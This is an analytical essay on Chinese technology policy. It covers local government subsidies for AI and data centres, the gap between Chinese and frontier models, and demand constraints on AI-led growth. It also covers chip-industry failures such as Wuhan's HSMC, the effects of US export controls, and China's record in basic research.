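Local governments now offer AI companies much of what they once offered carmakers. The robot maker Agibot pays no tax or rent on its premises in Shanghai's Pudong district. Some cities give small companies computing vouchers that cover part of their bill for rented computing power. APARC describes local governments pooling tax revenue with capital from local state companies in new investment vehicles.

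Mayors have also built data centres, with less success. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that local governments raced to build them to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the local grid could power them. Mayors were judged on the data centres they built rather than on how much those centres were used.

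Guizhou, a mountainous inland province, shows how state-guided investment can go wrong. About ten years ago, a fund with central and local government money invested around 150 billion yuan there, mostly in data storage and cloud computing. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang notes that the companies building the data centres were based on the coast, the server parts came from elsewhere and few local customers wanted the capacity.

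The waste matters more in AI than in solar because China is short of advanced chips. Scattered small data centres compete for the same limited supply, and Schaefer says they use the chips less efficiently than the big cloud companies can, so rivalry between mayors can make the national shortage worse. Beijing is responding by taking back some control over where new centres go and building a national network that sends work to underused centres.

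Mayors have another reason to build, because land sales bring in less than they used to. Caixin Global's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) says that local governments are using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres, which they hope will replace property. It calls this hope a mirage, partly because AI creates fewer jobs than property does, as a data centre needs few staff once it is running.

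### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are close to the frontier. As of 10 March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-scoring language models on one widely used index, according to Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). In August, after the release of Kimi K3, the state newspaper China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) said that a gap of six to twelve months had "largely closed".

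The newspaper has an interest in saying so, and a count of high-scoring models doesn't show how far the best Chinese model is behind the leading one. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, has been more cautious. He told Campbell that China was still a few years behind on chips but catching up fast on models.

A lag of a few months would be small enough for Jin's argument to work, because most firms take longer than that to reorganise their business around a new tool.

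### Who is using them?

It is less clear that China is adopting AI faster than other countries. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, told Campbell that doing well on benchmarks is different from improving a business, and that the United States is "very well positioned" for what he calls a diffusion marathon. America has historically been much better than China at spreading general-purpose technologies. One example is cloud computing, through which many firms rent AI. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, because many Chinese state companies and agencies run their own machines.

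Driverless taxis are a better example for Jin. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, points out in the DigiChina forum that they operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones. Local governments matter because companies need permission to test cars on public roads. Even so, driverless taxis have little of the ride-hailing market in Chinese cities. Campbell reports that Baidu's roughly 1,000 cars in Wuhan have about 1% of the city's market, while a similar number of Waymo's cars have about a quarter of San Francisco's.

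Chinese models have also spread abroad, helped by their low price. The developer MiniMax aims to match OpenAI's services at about a tenth of the cost. Campbell reports that Airbnb's chief executive chose Alibaba's Qwen model over ChatGPT, calling it "fast and cheap", and that the American investment firm Social Capital prefers Moonshot's Kimi K2 to American models. Two companies are too few to show a trend, but both could easily have paid for an American model.

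American companies' use of Chinese models is a form of diffusion, but the productivity gains go to those companies. The developer of an open-weight model may not even receive a fee. This fits Jin's view that both countries can benefit, and it makes diffusion a doubtful way for one country to beat the other.

### Weak demand or cheap deployment?

The Stanford economists Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that China can't lead such a revolution, because industrial revolutions need strong demand as well as good technology. High American wages give firms a reason to automate. China has weak demand, too much capacity and falling prices, and automation fixes none of these. Chenggang Xu helped develop the theory of competition between local officials that Jin's account builds on.

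A hypothetical firm employs 100 people to make 100 units, and AI raises their productivity by 8%. If the firm can sell 108 units, everyone keeps their job. If it can sell only 100, it needs about 93 people, and the seven who lose their jobs will spend less at other firms.

Their second argument concerns computing power. They say the United States controls about 75% of the world's total and China 15%. This directly challenges Jin's view, because a shortage of chips limits diffusion, the stage at which she thinks China is strong. A solar panel, once made, produces electricity for decades at almost no cost, but an AI model uses computing power every time it answers a question. Guo and Xu note that China's leading chatbots had between 10 and 150 million monthly users each, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Open-weight models partly avoid the problem abroad, because foreign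 users run them on their own machines.

Guo and Xu also claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. But few people in Britain could vote when its industrial revolution began, and imperial Germany was a leader in chemicals and electrical engineering.

Alex Yang, who teaches at London Business School, and Zhang, the law professor who wrote about driverless taxis, make the opposite case in *China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins*. They compare the Chinese state to a company that runs a platform. The state sets the direction, opens test zones, buys products and coordinates standards, and private firms compete fiercely on that platform. The firms may earn little, as in solar, but the country gains cheap technology and complete supply chains. In robots and driverless cars, each machine in use also collects data that improves the next version.

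Yang and Zhang concede that this approach risks bad investments and chronic overcapacity. They also think the United States may well keep its lead if the largest rewards go to whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task. But if the value comes from cheap and widespread use, America could build the best models and still lose. Much of the state activity they describe is national, such as the computing grid and the rules on data, so even if they are right, mayors would not deserve most of the credit.

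So far, the economic figures for 2026 fit Guo and Xu's worry about demand. Huang (2026), in *China’s K-shaped economy and its K-shaped Policy Regime*, reports that exports rose by 13.4% in the first half of the year and retail sales by only 1.3%. AI has helped China's economy largely through exports. Chips, computers and computer parts accounted for 40% of export growth in 2026, according to Caixin's *中国出口能否延续高增长？* (2026), which also cites researchers who see signs that the American AI boom is cooling. As long as foreign demand lasts, it can make up for weak demand at home, as it did in the early years of solar.

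Economists in China share the concern. They fear that AI will raise supply while reducing wages and spending, according to *AI Boom Could Undermine China’s Push for Consumption-Led Growth, Economists Warn* (Bao, 2026). On 23 October 2026 the State Council told local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI deployment in industries that employ many people. According to *China’s AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), such an explicit call to slow down is new, although policy as a whole still strongly favours diffusion. Mayors now have instructions both to spread AI quickly and to protect jobs, and by Jin's reasoning they will follow whichever one affects their promotion.

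## Computer chips and basic research

Jin's examples of failure come from industries in which foreign companies had a long head start. The clearest is the petrol engine. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that China had "nothing" to show for its efforts there.

### Petrol engines

From 1994, foreign carmakers could build cars in China only through joint ventures in which a Chinese partner held at least half. Beijing hoped the Chinese partners would learn to make good cars themselves. In a May 2023 Project Syndicate interview, *Keyu Jin Says More…*, Jin said that China pushed harder for foreign technology in this industry than in any other, but still could not compete in it.

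Much of what foreign companies knew about engines was in the heads of their engineers and suppliers. The Chinese partners also had little reason to develop their own engines. They earned good money selling Volkswagens and Buicks, and a rival engine would have cost a lot and probably been worse. He Guangyuan, a former minister of machinery, compared the joint ventures to opium. Jie Bai, Panle Barwick and colleagues studied the quality of cars made in China and found that Chinese firms did learn from their foreign partners, but that most of the improvement in their cars had other causes.

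"Nothing" is an overstatement, because Chinese firms had caught up enough to sell cheap petrol cars abroad, though they still couldn't beat Toyota. China exported about 4.9 million vehicles in 2023, according to its carmakers' association, and only about a quarter of them were electric or plug-in hybrid. Many of the rest went to Russia, which Western and Japanese carmakers had recently left.

### A chip factory in Wuhan

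A chip industry is harder for a mayor to build than a solar industry. A solar factory can start selling fairly soon, and a buyer can easily check whether a panel works. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars before it makes anything a customer will buy, and few people outside the industry can tell whether it ever will.

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) started in November 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan (almost $20 billion). It intended to make chips at 14 nanometres and then at 7. A smaller number means a more advanced process, and no company in mainland China had yet reached either. The founders had no background in chipmaking. Their firm paid none of the 90% it owed of the 2 billion yuan in registered capital, while Wuhan's Dongxihu district paid its 10% share, 200 million yuan.

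In 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chipmaking. That December it held a ceremony for the arrival of a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch firm ASML. A few weeks later it pledged the unused machine to a local bank for a loan of 580 million yuan. Wuhan's government said investment in the project had reached 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. In July 2020 the district admitted that the money was running out. The district took over HSMC that November, and in February 2021 the company, which never sold a chip, told its remaining staff to leave.

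HSMC's founders were closer to con men than to engineers, so it would be unfair to judge the mayor economy by that company alone. But *Outlook*, an official magazine, counted six chip projects of at least 10 billion yuan each that had stalled in five provinces in little more than a year. In October 2020 China's planning agency complained that firms with no experience, technology or talent were entering the industry, and warned local governments that they would answer for the projects they backed. When Hefei rescued NIO, by contrast, its officials could see the company's cars on the road.

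### Mayors or Beijing?

Jin says China now pursues technology through a whole-of-nation system, in which the central government mobilises state bodies, companies and universities behind one goal. At the World Bank she traced this system to the nuclear weapons and satellite programme of the Mao era. She also likened it to China's pursuit of Olympic gold medals, in which nobody worried about the cost.

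In a whole-of-nation programme, Beijing chooses the goal and often the company too, whereas in the promotion tournament many cities try and most fail. Beijing's third national chip fund, launched in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, steered money to equipment makers and to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to AI Central.

Mayors still matter, most clearly in memory chips. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, says subsidies helped create China's two largest memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. CXMT is in Hefei, which agreed in 2017 to raise four-fifths of the 18 billion yuan for the company's first project. YMTC is in Wuhan, like HSMC, but it grew out of a chipmaker that local governments had set up in 2006. The national fund was an early investor in YMTC. Cities have also helped pay for SMIC's new factories.

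Local money helped build the industry, but it worked best when it went to companies with experienced engineers, often alongside money from Beijing. The rivalry Jin stresses, with many mayors each wanting a champion, fits the stalled projects better than the successful ones, so chips are weak evidence for competition between mayors. They are not a clean success for central direction either, because anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the national chip fund in 2022.

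### Did export controls help China?

Jin claims that US restrictions helped China's chip industry. She says the industry stalled for 20 years while Chinese companies could import the best chips, because nobody would spend billions on an inferior substitute. The United States cut off the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, and from 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to the whole country. Jin calls China's response "crisis innovation". The Asymmetric's *Checking China Chokeholds Chokepoints* describes how state media listed 35 technologies in which China depended dangerously on foreigners, and how the main science funding body started an emergency project on the problem.

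Jin exaggerated when she told the World Bank audience that science and technology had never really been a priority for China's leadership until the American controls. China adopted a 15-year science plan in 2006, set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, in 2015. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington institute, also argues that the party's doctrine of self-reliance is older than the controls.

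Her claim holds up better for companies. American Affairs, a policy journal, argues that without the export controls Chinese chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use inferior Chinese machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory gets 90 good chips out of 100 with a foreign machine and 75 with a Chinese one. The Chinese machine will improve only if some factory uses it, reports the faults and bears the losses. While the foreign machine is for sale, each factory would rather leave that to a competitor. When an export ban stops them from buying it, they all become the Chinese toolmaker's customers at once.

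There is good historical evidence for this mechanism from France. The economist Réka Juhász found that mechanised cotton spinning grew most in the French regions that Napoleon's blockade of British trade best protected from British competition. Jin instead says that the blockade indirectly led to Britain's industrial revolution, which began decades before the blockade.

The number of chips China makes has grown somewhat faster since 2018 than it did before. Official figures show output rising from 65 billion chips in 2010 to 174 billion in 2018, or about 13% a year. By 2025 it had reached roughly 480 billion, which is growth of about 16% a year. But these totals count a chip for a washing machine the same as an AI processor. Phones offer a rough measure of progress in advanced chips, because analysts can take them apart and see how the main processor was made.

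| Process | First phones with a TSMC processor | First phones with an SMIC processor | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2020 | 5 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

SMIC has stayed about five years behind TSMC without the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its best chips. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell these machines to China since 2019. Staying that close without them is remarkable engineering, but the gap has not narrowed. The table slightly understates the gap, because SMIC's 2025 process still has a lower transistor density than TSMC's 5 nm process. The table also omits cost and the share of chips that come out faulty.

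Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* accepts that the export controls delayed China's most advanced chipmaking processes by several years, even though it considers them a failing policy. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, support the controls and agree that they slowed China, but warn that it is using older machines to narrow the gap in AI hardware. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can give the United States time but not a lasting lead.

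Chinese companies have also got round the controls by smuggling chips and by renting American ones in data centres abroad. Washington issued a rule against such renting on 16 November 2026. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who conceded that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power but expected a faster shift to Chinese chips.

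Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under different policies. With strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 much depends on China's own factories:

| American policy | Advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Advantage in 2030 if it grows fast |
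|---|---|---|
| Looser, with access to rented chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they allow a rough test of Jin's argument. Suppose she is entirely right, and Chinese output grows fast only if Washington is strict. Then the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold whichever policy Washington chooses. Strict controls would put China through several years of scarcer computing power, but leave it with factories that Washington could not shut down. If output would have grown fast anyway, strict controls leave China worse off. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* supports the second view, arguing that China already knows the United States could cut it off at any time and so will go on supporting its own chipmakers whether or not the controls tighten.

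The evidence so far suggests that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese machines, as Jin says, but also slowed the chipmakers down. Jin has shown that China responded energetically, but not that it benefited from the controls.

### Why breakthroughs are rare

A whole-of-nation programme works best when someone else has already shown that the goal is possible. SMIC knew that 7 nm chips could be made because TSMC was already selling them. Zero-to-one innovation has no such precedent, and Jin gives several reasons why it is rare in China.

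Jin blames investors first. A popular motto in China, "short, flat, fast", first described a winning volleyball strategy and later came to describe a style of business in which people back whatever will pay off quickly with little work. She thinks this attitude belongs to a stage of development and is already fading. She also blames schools, saying that Chinese students are very good at finding the answer to a problem but struggle when asked to write the question. Chinese researchers, she says, work more for money and less for the sake of knowledge than American researchers do.

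An inventor in China also has less to gain from success and more to lose from failure. Competitors copy good ideas without embarrassment, and the courts do little to stop them. Bankruptcy law is immature, and Jin says the head of a badly run company can end up in jail. Finance is tightly regulated. She thinks a country that wants radical breakthroughs has to tolerate risky capital and some people becoming "uncomfortably rich", and that China wants the breakthroughs without accepting either.

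Most of this is plausible, but Jin offers impressions rather than measurements, and one of her supporting arguments looks wrong. She says French civil law protects creditors, while English common law is more favourable to debtors. The best-known comparison of legal systems, by Rafael La Porta and colleagues in 1998, found that common-law countries protect creditors better. American bankruptcy law, which lets a failing company keep running while it reorganises, would have supported her argument better.

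Jin's list does not include mayors, who have two reasons to neglect research. The benefits come slowly, perhaps after a mayor has moved on. Anyone can also read the results, so the factory that profits from a discovery may be in a rival's city.

### Leaders in a hurry

Xueping Sun, an economist then at Stanford, tested the first of these reasons in *The Innovation Cost of Short Political Horizons* (2022). Sun matched the careers of 3,214 city leaders with spending and patents in 283 cities between 2000 and 2018. The average leader stayed in office about three and a half years.

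Leaders who left early may have differed in ability from those who stayed, or worked in different sorts of cities, so comparing the two groups would not be enough. Sun instead used the fact that a leader tends to rise faster when a former boss is running the province. Beijing decides when provincial leaders come and go, so a city leader can gain or lose such a connection for reasons unrelated to the city. She also allowed for whether leaders had the connection when they took office, since it may have got them the job.

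Connected leaders left about 12% sooner, or four to five months, and were about 20% more likely to be promoted. Their cities spent about 7% more on infrastructure (an imprecise estimate) and 10% less on science and technology. Economic growth was 1 percentage point higher at first and almost 2 points higher the next year, but about 1 point lower after seven to eight years. Applications for invention patents fell by about 12% immediately and were still about 8% lower in the seventh year.

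A connection could affect spending in other ways, for example by making a leader bolder or more corrupt. Sun's best answer to this objection comes from the younger leaders. A connection shortened their time in office without clearly raising their chance of promotion, and they shifted spending the most, with 21% more for infrastructure and 15% less for science.

The drop in patents seems too large to be a drop in invention. Shortening a leader's expected stay by a few months should not cut a city's inventions by an eighth, especially in the same year, when the research behind those patents was already done. Sun suggests that less official support discouraged firms from filing. The universities' patents barely changed for three years and then fell by up to a quarter, which looks more like a real loss of research.

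By contrast, *The Bright Side of Patron-Client Network* finds that firms in cities with connected leaders produced 8.7% more innovation. It identifies connections by past promotions instead of past bosses. The effect of connections is unsettled, but if Sun is right, rotating officials, which Jin values as a guard against corruption, also makes them worse at supporting research.

### What China spends and what it publishes

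Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular application in view. It made up 6.9% of China's research spending in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics, and slightly more than 7% in 2025. The American share is about 15%, according to the National Science Foundation. At market exchange rates, America spends roughly four times as much on basic research as China does. Adjusting for China's lower wages and prices would shrink that gap, perhaps to a factor of two, but would not close it.

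The five-year plan for 2021–25 set a target of more than 8% for basic research's share of R&D spending, which China missed. The party's proposals for the 2026–30 plan, adopted in October 2025, again call for a higher share and for long-term, stable funding, but name no figure. The chip goals are more concrete. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* lists targets reported before the plan's adoption, including 600 billion chips a year. By Jin's reasoning, officials will pay more attention to the chip targets because their superiors can measure progress toward them.

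Yet by another measure, China already leads the world in research. Jin told the World Bank that it was ahead of the United States in 35 of 41 cutting-edge fields. She gave no source, and her numbers do not match the most likely one, the technology tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. ASPI put China first in 37 of 44 technologies in 2023, in 57 of 64 in 2024 and in 66 of 74 in 2025. Her proportion is about right, however. In 2003–07, by ASPI's count, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies and China in only three.

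ASPI's ranking rests mainly on each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers in a field. Citations show whose work other researchers use, but many come from researchers in the same country. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found that Chinese scientists favour work from their own country more than scientists in any other major country do. After correcting for this, they ranked China fourth in citations across science, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The top 10% is also a broad category, so many solid improvements can outweigh a single discovery that opens a new field.

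Papers also don't show what a country can make. In 2024 ASPI moved China into first place in the design and fabrication of advanced chips, when SMIC was about five years behind TSMC. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) similarly finds striking headline figures in chips, AI and quantum technology but persistent lags in foundational areas, especially those under export controls. The citations do show that China has a very large number of capable scientists. That makes schooling a less likely cause of its weak record on breakthroughs, and money and incentives more likely ones.

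### Innovation under political control

Jin says little about censorship or one-party rule as causes of China's weakness in breakthrough innovation, though many Western scholars once thought them decisive. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which tight control stifles innovation but a ruler who loosens it risks losing power.

Lind (2025), in *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, argues that China innovated through what she calls "smart authoritarianism". The party kept political control but gave businesses and universities some autonomy, and let scientists travel and join research networks abroad. In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), she adds that the party often slows access to unwelcome information or drowns it out instead of banning it outright. As evidence of success,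 she cites China's entry into the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025 and its lead in solar panels, electric cars and drones.

This refutes the old claim that an autocracy can only copy. It doesn't contradict Jin, because most of Lind's examples are industries in which China improved and scaled up an existing technology, and Lind says that autocracies are not better at innovation than democracies. Her theory is hard to disprove, because she counted both Beijing's 2020 crackdown on its technology companies and its easing from 2023 as smart authoritarianism. A better test would be whether Chinese scientists open new fields as often as one would expect from their numbers and citations.
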